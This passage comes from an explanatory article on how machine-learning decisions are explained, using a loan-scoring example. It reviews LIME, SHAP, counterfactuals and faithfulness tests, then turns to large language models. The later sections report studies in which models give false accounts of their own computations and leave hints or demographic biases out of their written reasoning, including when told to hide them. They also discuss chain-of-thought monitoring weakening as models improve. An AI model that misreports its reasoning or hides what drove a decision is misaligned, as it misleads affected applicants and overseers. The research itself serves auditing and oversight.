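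Some variants multiply the gradient by the input. This gives 6, −3 and 1 for the applicant, the same values SHAP gives when it compares the applicant with an input of all zeros. Another variant, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a path from a starting point to the input before multiplying. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that LIME and several gradient methods all fit a linear formula to the model, but use different neighbourhoods and measures of fit. This is why the methods agree on the scorer, which is linear everywhere, but can disagree on a neural network.

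### Other people and correlated features

Every method makes assumptions about which features can vary separately, and most also depend on data about other people.

| Method | What it compares the applicant with | How it usually treats correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Invented variants, often drawn using the training data | Varies each one separately |
| SHAP | A population or reference case that someone chooses | Depends on the version |
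| Counterfactual | The nearest approved case, with other applicants setting the scale | Changes each one separately |
| Anchor | Sampled cases that fit the rule | Fixes those in the rule and takes the rest together from a real record |
| Gradient | A barely changed copy of the applicant, or a fixed starting point in some variants | Changes each one separately |

Varying features separately can produce descriptions of people who could not exist. If the lender also recorded age, LIME might generate a 20-year-old who has lived at the same address for thirty years. The model was not trained on any such person, so its score for them may mean very little, but the score still influences the explanation.

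The risk with counterfactuals is bad advice. Suppose the applicant finds a job that pays €4,000 but has to move house to take it. Years at the address fall to zero, the score is 8 − 3 + 0 = 5, and the lender refuses again. Wachter and colleagues accept that their method ignores such connections between features. They answer that people can also use counterfactuals to check their records for errors, and that treating each feature separately makes sense for that purpose. They add that an accurate model of how the features affect one another would be hard to build and to explain.

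One version of SHAP accounts for correlations between features. When only some of the applicant's features are known, it averages over people who share those features instead of over everyone. But it can give credit to a feature the model never uses. Merrick and Taly illustrate this with a moving company whose model recommends every man and no women. In their data, all the good lifters are men. For a man who is a good lifter, this version divides the credit equally between his sex and his lifting, although the model ignores lifting, so a purely discriminatory rule would appear to be based partly on ability.

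Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that each version has its uses. They trained a model to predict default on Lending Club loans, ranked each applicant's features with both versions, and set the features to their average values one at a time in that order. Predicted risk fell much faster with the ranking from the version that ignores correlations. This is weak evidence that the version is better in general, because for a linear model it measures almost exactly what the test does, which is how much the prediction changes when a feature is set to its average. But it does suit an applicant who wants to know what the bank's model responded to.

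The version that accounts for correlations did better in a simulation of cancer research, where the aim was to find which 40 of 1,000 genes affected the response to a drug, and so to understand the disease rather than the model. Chen and colleagues add that this version could also help detect discrimination, because it can give weight to a sensitive feature that the lender left out but that can be partly inferred from other features.

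## Whether computed explanations are faithful to the model

Anyone can check an explanation of the three-feature scorer against its formula, but nobody can check an explanation of a neural network so directly. It then becomes important whether the explanation is faithful to what the model does and whether it is stable. A stable explanation stays the same when nothing relevant has changed, for example when the program that produces it runs twice on the same applicant. An explanation can be stable without being faithful, because a program that gave missed payments as the reason for every refusal would be stable whatever model the lender used.

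### Measuring faithfulness

Most tests of faithfulness change the input and measure how the output changes. Comprehensiveness is how far the output falls when the tester removes the features the explanation ranks highest, and sufficiency is how far it falls when the tester keeps only those features. Infidelity is the gap between the output changes the attributions predict and those that occur. The "faithfulness estimate" in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) also compares attributions with changes in the prediction, and ranges from −1 to 1.

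*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such measures are not equivalent. Each is based on a particular meaning of "important" and favours the explanation method that shares it. In the scorer example, the refused applicant earns €3,000, has missed one payment, has lived at the same address for one year and scores 4. If the tester "removes" each feature by replacing it with the average applicant's value, the address changes the score most, by 3 points, and SHAP's ranking looks the most faithful. If the tester adds one unit to each feature instead, the missed payment changes the score most and LIME's ranking looks the most faithful. If the tester sets each feature to zero, income changes the score most.

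Unsurprisingly, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that the criteria conflict. Another common check is whether the attributions add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the average score. SHAP's attributions of −1, −1.5 and −3 add up to this gap, but so would −5.5 for income and zero for the other two.

A better test checks explanations against a model that is itself interpretable. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained an explainable boosting machine on an American health survey to identify people who had had a heart attack. They then compared the model's own ranking of its features with the rankings that explanation methods produced from outside, scoring each method on how closely the order matched and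 how many of the top ten features the two rankings shared. The test favours SHAP, because in an additive model SHAP recovers each feature's curve, minus its average. It also measures average importance over many people, which can be right when individual explanations are wrong.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP on 116 features extracted from inside a language model. When the researchers altered each feature and measured the effect, SHAP's scores correlated weakly with the size of the effect (0.26 to 0.28) and did not correlate significantly with its direction.

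### Scrambling the model

Everything a network has learned is in its weights. If an explanation stays the same after someone replaces the weights with random numbers, it cannot describe what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied this test to several kinds of saliency map. They used a large network for photographs and smaller ones for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and randomised the layers one by one, starting from the output.

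In a second test, they shuffled the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a 7 might be labelled 2. The networks memorised more than 95% of these false labels but did no better than chance on new images. Any explanation that depends on the relationship between images and labels should look quite different for such a network than for one trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses gradients from one of the network's later layers, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed however many layers the researchers scrambled, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any information about the network. Guided GradCAM, which combines guided backpropagation with GradCAM, also failed.

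With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible in the map after the researchers scrambled several blocks of layers. But when positive and negative values were distinguished, the map's correlation with the original fell to about zero almost immediately. A person judging by eye could have mistaken the scrambled network's map for a real explanation.

Passing the check shows only that a map depends on the model, not that the map is accurate. Failing it may also be weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a revised test by Yona and colleagues that used images combining several objects or parts of objects, and guided backpropagation passed it. Researchers still use the original check as a minimum standard. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new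 method, whose maps changed greatly when the weights were randomized.

### Running the same method twice

In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) measured how much LIME and SHAP explanations vary from run to run because of random sampling. The model being explained predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP across repeated explanations of the predictions for the same 120 people.

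Patel then grouped ages into 3, 5 or 10 bands before giving them to the model. This changed the predicted class for at most 5.8% of people. But for between 45% and 94% of people, depending on the bands, the predicted class stayed the same while SHAP's attribution for age changed by more than the normal variation between reruns. The order of the features barely changed, and for a typical person the top three stayed the same. If a lender grouped ages this way, the main reasons listed in a refusal letter would probably stay the same, but any points given for each reason would change.

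Across several datasets and models, however, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* found that rerunning SHAP could also change the order of the features, even when the model was confident in its prediction. Better sampling reduced the problem but did not remove it. Patel's rankings may have been steadier because the model had only 12 features. These form 4,096 possible groups, and each SHAP run sampled 1,500. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* recommends treating a single run as one draw from a range of possible results. A lender could follow this advice by running SHAP many times and reporting only the reasons that keep appearing.

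### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They said methods disagreed when they gave different top features, ranked features in a different order or gave the same feature opposite signs. They did not expect the numbers to match, since LIME and SHAP use different scales. One interviewee had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan and another in which it counted against refusal.

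Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures of disagreement and applied them to six explanation methods. One of their models was a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk categories from seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two feature rankings tended to run in opposite directions for some defendants. Disagreement was generally greater on a German credit dataset with 20 features, and greater still on news articles, where for most pairs fewer than a tenth of the top words matched in both rank and sign. LIME and SHAP ranked image regions similarly (a correlation of 0.90), but two gradient methods' rankings of individual pixels were almost uncorrelated (0.001).

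These figures overstate how often a method is wrong. On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input, and integrated gradients agreed with gradients multiplied by the input. The two pairs disagreed with each other, as one would expect if the first measures how steeply the output responds to a feature and the second measures the feature's contribution relative to a starting point. Disagreement alone does not show which explanation is unfaithful.

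The practitioners had no good way to decide either. In a second study, 25 people compared pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network. When they saw a disagreement, they chose SHAP in two-thirds of the cases in which it was an option. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Choosing by intuition is risky because the explanation that looks wrong may be correctly showing a fault in the model. Only 14 participants said they had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, five had no solution, and two tried to measure faithfulness. The paper's much-quoted figure of 86% for arbitrary or missing methods therefore represents 12 of 14 people.

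Engineers can also train a model so that explanation methods agree about it, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes. A lender would then less often have to choose between conflicting explanations, but methods can agree and still all be misleading.

### Why an attribution can be no better than a guess

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that a refused applicant who sees a positive attribution for income cannot safely conclude that a higher income would raise the score. The result applies to a large family of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients. In these methods, the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and if a model only adds up separate contributions from its features, each feature gets the attribution it would have had on its own.

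Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and SHAP compares the applicant with someone who earns €1,000 and scores 2. The applicant earns €3,000 and scores 4, so the attribution for income is +2. Two quite different models fit these facts:

| Monthly income | Score under model A | Score under model B |
|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | 2 | 2 |
| €2,000 | 3 | 5 |
| €3,000 (the applicant) | 4 | 4 |
| €4,000 | 5 | 3 |

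A raise would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B, but the attribution is +2 for both. The general proof likewise keeps the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and changes it elsewhere until the attribution has whatever value is needed.

Now suppose someone uses the attribution to decide whether raising a feature would raise the score. Sensitivity is the chance of answering "yes" when it would, and specificity is the chance of answering "no" when it would not, each taken for the model on which the method does worst. The theorem is that

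> sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin already gives 0.5 + 0.5. The result holds only for sufficiently flexible models, which include ordinary neural networks but not linear formulas. It also applies to judging whether a model responds to a feature at all. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on survival.

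The theorem concerns the worst case and may not describe a particular lender's model, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval, and asked both questions about real examples. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) adds that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions if the features are correlated, while attributions to groups of features can succeed.

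The remedy is to test the model directly. To find out whether a raise would help, the lender can run the model again with a higher income. Broader questions take more runs. In one example from Bilodeau and colleagues, the question was whether changing ten features by 5% could move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs were enough to identify over 90% of the models where it could, with no false alarms, provided the output cannot change too abruptly.

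### What an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues ask more generally how much an explanation reveals about the model's behaviour towards other people. F is the set of all models that the applicant considers possible. Once the applicant knows the score, only the models that give that score remain, and these form the set F_predict. The explanation narrows this set to F_explain, the models that would also have produced the same explanation. The explanation is informative if, for a random sample of other people, there is some chance that F_predict allows a pattern of scores that F_explain does not.

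If the refused applicant knows that the lender uses a linear formula, a gradient is as informative as an explanation can be. The score of 4 and the gradient of 2, −3 and 1 determine the whole formula, and the applicant can calculate anyone's score. Without that knowledge, the lender might equally be using this model:

> Second score = first score − [(income − 3)² + (missed payments − 1)² + (years − 1)²]

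Here "first score" is the original formula, with income in thousands of euros. For the refused applicant, the part in brackets and its slope are both zero, so both models give a score of 4 and the same gradient. The scores differ for everyone with different facts. The person from the first section who earns €2,000, has no missed payments and has lived at the same address for four years scores 8 under the first model and gets the loan, but scores 8 − (1 + 1 + 9) = −3 under the second and is refused. Multiplying the part in brackets by another number could give that person any score without changing the refused applicant's prediction or gradient.

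The gradient becomes useful again if there is a limit on how quickly the slope can change. If the multiplier can only lie between −0.1 and 0.1, the other person's score must lie between 6.9 and 9.1, and the lender approves the loan at any score in that range. Günther and colleagues proved similar results for other explanations.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the recipient knows that |
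|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even one with a limit on its slope | The slope itself cannot change too quickly |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is below a stated limit |
| Anchor with exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is below a stated limit |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree is shallow, or the score changes slowly and the lender gives the counterfactual's score |

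An anchor without exceptions is informative even for very deep trees, because it determines the model's decision for everyone who fits the rule. A counterfactual that is provably the nearest is also informative, because it guarantees that any application closer to the original would fail. But the search programs people use do not normally prove that a counterfactual is the nearest. Collecting more explanations of the uninformative kinds does not make them informative, since a sufficiently flexible model can match any finite number of them and still behave in any way on other inputs.

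This standard is strict because it counts an explanation as informative only if it rules something out with certainty. A developer may reasonably treat an explanation as evidence that some models are more likely than others, but Günther and colleagues leave that kind of reasoning to future work. Their proofs also assume features that can take any value, like income. The number of missed payments doesn't fit this assumption, since many applicants share exactly the same number. The theorems therefore establish what an explanation cannot guarantee, but not how often it misleads people. The experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues are better evidence of how often that happens, and their results are not encouraging for SHAP.

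### Explainers with something to lose

These results hold even if the lender is honest and does its best. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) considers what happens when the lender has a reason not to. Engineers debugging a model want the most revealing explanation they can get, but a bank that has refused a loan expects the applicant to use the explanation against it, so it prefers one that is hard to dispute.

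The bank chooses the explanation method, the settings, the comparison group and the model itself. On a German credit dataset, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person under a typical black-box model. Fewer than half of those that worked for one model also worked for another that had reached the same decision. In a medical example, SHAP explanations of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same kind of model trained on random labels. Companies can also produce explanations that conceal what a model relies on.

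Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. An inspector would therefore have nothing to compare the bank's explanation with, and could not easily object to the bank's choice of explanation. The inspector could check whether the explanation matches the model's outputs, but only with permission to run the model. Anyone with that permission would do better to ignore the explanation and test the model directly, for example by comparing how it treats men and women.

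This argument is convincing for inspectors but less so for applicants, who usually cannot run the model and would otherwise have no explanation. Although the decision has no single true reason, a statement about it can still be false. If the bank writes that an income of €4,000 a month would have secured the loan, one run of the model can prove it wrong. The argument is strongest against a list of "main factors", which the bank can adjust without writing anything false.

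Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, reach a similar conclusion from law. Courts and agencies must give reasons partly because people tend to decide more carefully when they have to justify their decisions. This requirement does not make a program more careful, and an explanation computed after a decision cannot improve it. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that explanations to the people affected mainly strengthen the decision-maker's authority.

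### Debugging, and explanations with guarantees

Bordt and colleagues and Günther and colleagues both accept that computed explanations are useful for debugging and exploring data. A developer can test an explanation before relying on it. When LIME showed that a program was sorting posts about religion by the word "Posting", the developers could delete the word and see whether the prediction changed. Checking a wrong explanation would have taken them a few minutes, but a refused applicant who acts on one may spend a year improving the wrong thing.

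For higher-stakes decisions, Günther and colleagues suggest supplementing the explanation with more information, such as a limit on how complex the model is or how quickly its output can change. Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant that without the missed payment the score would have been 7, one point above the threshold. This explanation alone describes only one hypothetical application. If the lender also guarantees that the score never changes by more than 4 points per unit of distance, with €1,000 of income as one unit, then without the missed payment the loan would still be approved if income were €250 lower. The applicant cannot check the guarantee, so someone with access to the model would have to confirm it.

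## Explaining the outputs of large language models

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a neural network that produces text one word or part of a word at a time, based on all the text so far. A lender can give the model an applicant's bank statements and covering letter, rather than just three numbers, along with its own lending policy, and ask for a decision with reasons.

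LIME, SHAP and counterfactual searches start from a list of features, and free text has no such list. A missed payment might appear as a line in a bank statement, an apology in the letter, or both. LIME can delete words and rerun the model, but deleting "never" from "I have never missed a payment" changes the facts given to the model. For a 1,000-word letter, SHAP would have about 10³⁰¹ groups of words to consider. The decision may also depend on something nobody thought of as an input, such as the applicant's tone.

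Unlike a credit-scoring model, a language model can write an explanation of its own answer, either afterwards, when someone asks, or beforehand, by writing out reasoning that leads to the answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Researchers can also study the computation inside the network directly. What makes an explanation faithful to the model differs in each case.

| Source of the explanation | What would make it faithful | How to test it |
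|---|---|---|
| An account requested afterwards | The factors it names are the ones that decided the answer | Change those factors and rerun the model |
| Reasoning written before the answer | The answer depends on the reasoning, which omits nothing important | Alter the reasoning, or plant a factor and see whether the reasoning mentions it |
| A reading of the internal computation | The parts identified really produce the answer | Alter those parts and see whether the answer changes as predicted |

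### Asking the model afterwards

When an applicant asks why the lender refused the loan, the model produces its reply as it produces any other text. Nothing in that process makes the reply depend on how the decision was made, but the training data contain many examples of good reasons for refusing a loan.

A large language model can give a false explanation of how it reached a correct answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the approximate size of the total while another worked out its last digit, and together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, which involves carrying the 1. That method is valid and gives the right answer, so someone checking the explanation line by line would find no mistake,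 even though the network did not use it. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing sums.

A loan refusal letter could be wrong in the same way. It might cite a missed payment, which the lending policy does count against applicants, when a different factor had decided the outcome.

### Planting a hint

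Reasoning written before the answer is more likely to be faithful than reasoning written after it, because the model uses that text in producing the answer. It can work like the intermediate steps of a long multiplication on paper, but it may also have no effect on the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The effect on the answer varied considerably from task to task.

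A model's written reasoning can omit something that influenced its answer, even when the model needs that reasoning to reach the answer. Researchers test for this by adding hints to questions. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues added biases, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

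Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. The models switched to that wrong answer in 10,276 cases. Another language model judged that the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%.

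These percentages are rough. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% this time instead of 39%, which Young attributes partly to more explicit hints. A second way of judging the same cases raised the overall figure from 69.7% to 82.6%. The differences between hints are more informative. The reasoning acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. A model's reasoning may therefore disclose one influence but omit another.

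An applicant would normally see only the final answer, which was much less likely to mention the hint. By a cruder keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned it, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the information, but the prompt only asked them to select an answer, so brevity may explain part of the gap. The lender may not see the full reasoning either. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives customers summaries of its models' reasoning, and some Anthropic models omit the reasoning by default.

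In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models clues to a user's preferences, for example that the user was politically conservative. They put the clue either in the user's message or in material retrieved by a software tool, such as emails. They then checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter test than whether it mentioned the clue. Every model did worse when the clue came through a tool, by between 8 and 77 percentage points, and every model did worse when it had to infer the preference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between message and tool by at most 7 points. A lender's model would probably retrieve bank statements through a tool and draw its own inferences from them, so it would be working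 under both of the conditions in which the models did worse.

### What the reasoning leaves out of a loan decision

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested how language models make loan decisions. They created pairs of applications meant to differ in only one respect, and asked seven models to approve or reject each application and give their reasoning. They looked for factors that significantly shifted a model's decisions but were cited in its reasoning in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

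Two applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other, without citing religion in its reasoning for either. In the rejection, it treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem. In the approval, it reasoned that creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

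In loan decisions, five of the seven models favoured women by roughly 2 to 3 percentage points without citing gender. Google's Gemma 3 27B approved applications 4.4 percentage points more often when they were written in a formal tone. In a hiring task, five models favoured women and five favoured candidates with names associated with Black Americans, again without citing these factors. The explanation given to a rejected candidate would have mentioned only skills and experience.

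Most decisions didn't depend on these factors, and the applications were synthetic. Rewriting an application to change one factor may also have changed something else. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of the factors they had planned to test for this reason, and some flawed pairs may have remained. Their method also counts a factor as cited when the model's reasoning mentions it only to dismiss it, so it can miss cases where the factor did influence the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast, for instance, was counted as citing applicants' demographics when it described them as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting".

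To check whether comparing paired decisions reveals hidden bias, Arcuschin and colleagues told a model to favour certain applicants and to keep this out of its reasoning. The comparison exposed 85% of these secret biases. An auditor could not have counted on finding any of them by reading the reasoning.

### Less need to write things down

Written reasoning must arguably be informative when a task is too hard for a model to do without it. That argument covers fewer tasks as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute estimates the hardest mathematics problems a model can solve without written working, measured by the time a strong competition student would need. Until recently the limit was about 6 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has raised it to about 40, according to the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A loan decision like the one in the running example takes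 a person much less than 40 minutes, so such a model could probably reach it without writing anything down, and any reasoning it did write might play little part in the decision.

The institute also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they still struggled to do it over tens of thousands of words. The test suggests that a lender could instruct a model to use a factor without mentioning it, since the reasoning behind one loan decision is short. The test doesn't show how often models omit things without being told to.

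OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces models' ability to reason without writing, and their control over what they write, to ordinary steps in building better models. Models that predict text more accurately after initial training also reason better without writing. Later training by trial and error, or on text generated by other models, can increase this control. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect measures of how revealing written reasoning is, but expects the reasoning to become less revealing as models grow more capable. Developers also use written reasoning to catch misbehaving AI systems. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties this use depends on are weakening.

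### Reading the network itself

Anthropic's researchers could show that the model's account of the sum was false only because they had identified patterns inside the network that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how one pattern leads to another. Researchers call these patterns "features" too, although they are part of the network's workings rather than facts fed into it.

A tracing can also be wrong, so the researchers test it by changing the network's internal activity. The network first activated a pattern for Texas when completing the sentence about the capital of the state where Dallas is. When the researchers replaced this pattern with the one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is strong evidence that the network used that intermediate step. Using the same techniques, the researchers found signs of a real calculation when Claude worked out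 the square root of 0.64, but none when it claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number.

Anthropic said in 2025 that its method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, and that its tools, rather than the model, might have produced some of what the method showed. A person needed several hours to understand how the model processed a prompt of a few dozen words, and a loan file can contain thousands.

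Large language models are hard to explain partly because researchers must choose which parts to examine. The obvious choice is neurons, the individual intermediate quantities in a network's layers, but researchers had found some that seemed to respond to unrelated things. A famous one in an image model responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore trained a second model to translate the neurons' activity into cleaner concepts. This approach is open to Rudin's objection that an imitation must be wrong somewhere.

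In 2026 several groups argued that the neurons had been readable all along. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, blames the earlier failures mostly on fixable flaws in network design and weak tools. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at both what activates each neuron and what it contributes to the output. One neuron responded to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the fourth Gospel, because it promotes the word "John" for both, as in John the Ripper and John the apostle. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

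In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the company Goodfire had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in one open model. Given a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step increased the open model's prediction error by only 2.9%, which suggests that someone interpreting the model can ignore most of them.

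That still leaves a lot to read. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needs about twenty times as many neurons per word or part of a word as the smallest. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. So researchers can now describe a model's parts much better than they can explain a whole decision.

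For now, the more practical use is in audits. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had given a model. But the neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained for the purpose. An auditor might look for neurons that represent religion in a lender's model, silence them and see whether any loan decisions change. This requires access to the network's internals, which applicants usually don't have, and neither do lenders that rent the model from a developer.

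### Can a model write the reasons that a law requires?

Some laws, such as American credit law, require organisations to say why they refused someone. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which identifies what led to a decision, from a justification, which argues that the decision was right. Language models are good at justification. Given a refusal and a lending policy, a model can write a letter that persuasively applies the policy to the applicant's file. That letter may not meet a duty to state the actual reasons, because it may not identify what led to the refusal.

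Applicants use reasons to prepare a rebuttal and to judge whether an appeal is worth making, so a false reason leads them to contest the wrong thing. It may also discourage them from appealing at all. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite evidence that people are more willing to comply with a computer's request when it comes with a justification, even an empty one.

Their broader objection is that a legal reason normally states a rule that applies beyond the case at hand. If a lender tells someone that one missed payment is too many at an income of €3,000, it should treat the next applicant in that position the same way. Unlike human decision-makers, a model does not feel bound by what it has said before. The law can still bind the lender, which makes the objection less decisive. A lender that could be penalised for giving false reasons in its letters would have an incentive to check them before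 sending them.

It could check a stated reason by removing the missed payment from the file and running the model again, several times if its answers vary. If the model now approves the loan, the missed payment mattered. Asking the model what would have changed its decision can't replace this test. Arcuschin and colleagues cite research in which models asked such questions proposed changes that were either far larger than necessary or too small to alter the decision.

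If someone had tested whether the missed payment made the difference and found that it did, a lender could honestly say so in a model-written letter. It is much harder to show that the letter gives every reason. The effect of religion on Claude Sonnet 4's decisions became visible only across many pairs of applications, and most applicants would have got the same decision either way. A lender can look for such effects in its model as a whole, but it cannot rule out every unmentioned influence on a particular refusal.

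The problem mostly disappears if the three-feature scorer makes the decision and the language model only writes the letter. The lender can then check every sentence in the letter against the scorer's arithmetic. Having a loan officer sign off on the language model's decision helps only if the officer reconsiders the case. If the officer only copies the model's reasons into the letter, those reasons are as likely to be wrong as before.

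## What people understand from explanations

A reader can misunderstand a refusal letter even if every sentence in it is true. Understandability depends on the reader, so researchers have to test people to measure it. Their tests measure at least four things, and a person can do well on one and badly on another.

| What researchers measure | How to test it with the three-feature scorer |
|---|---|
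| Feeling that one understands | Ask readers how clear the explanation was |
| Predicting the model | Ask what the refused applicant would score with an income of €3,500 (the answer is 5) |
| Noticing its mistakes | Show readers someone who earns €20,000 a month, has missed ten payments and scores 11, enough for approval, and see whether they object |
| Deciding better | Have loan officers use the scores on old applications, and count how often they pick borrowers who repaid |

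Researchers had tested only about 20% of explanation methods on users, according to a survey cited in *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025). In the best-known experiments, participants receive advice from a model and then make a decision, as a loan officer might. A refused applicant has no such decision to make, so results on how well people predict what a model will do and notice its mistakes matter more for applicants.

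### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. Some participants saw the formula's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, the formula used either two features or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments with the same predicted prices, so only the presentation of the model could explain differences in behaviour.

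In the first experiment, participants began by guessing what the model would predict. Those who saw the two-feature formula guessed much more accurately than everyone else. Based on the published test statistics, the gap was about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment of this kind.

But people who saw the simple formula followed it no more closely than people who saw a black box with eight features. On ordinary apartments the formula was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better to accept its prices. Those who saw the formula reported slightly more confidence in its predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this had no visible effect on their own price estimates.

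Participants who could see the formula's weights were worse at correcting its mistakes than participants who saw a black box. One apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula, which added $350,000 for every bathroom, priced it far too high. Participants who saw the weights had the information to spot the problem, yet they stayed closer to the inflated price. The difference was only about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment, but it appeared again in the second and was about 0.35 in the fourth.

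Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartment. In the fourth experiment, they warned some participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual, and the harm from seeing the weights essentially disappeared. People who predicted the model well may also have stuck to the high price they had just written down. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the fourth experiment left out the guessing step and seeing the weights still harmed participants who got no warning.

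These experiments tested one kind of model on one task, with members of the public rather than professionals. Visible weights can still help someone who is looking for a model's faults. The researchers knew which apartments the model would misprice because they could read its weights. Participants who were busy pricing apartments apparently didn't use the weights this way.

### Experts who misread the plots

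Data scientists might do better, since explanation tools are largely for them. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave eleven of them a model that predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, so the predictions jumped at that age. Each participant explored the model with either SHAP plots or the curves of an additive model.

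The eleven participants identified an average of 2.5 of the six problems, and only four noticed anything wrong with the ages. Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the jump at 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

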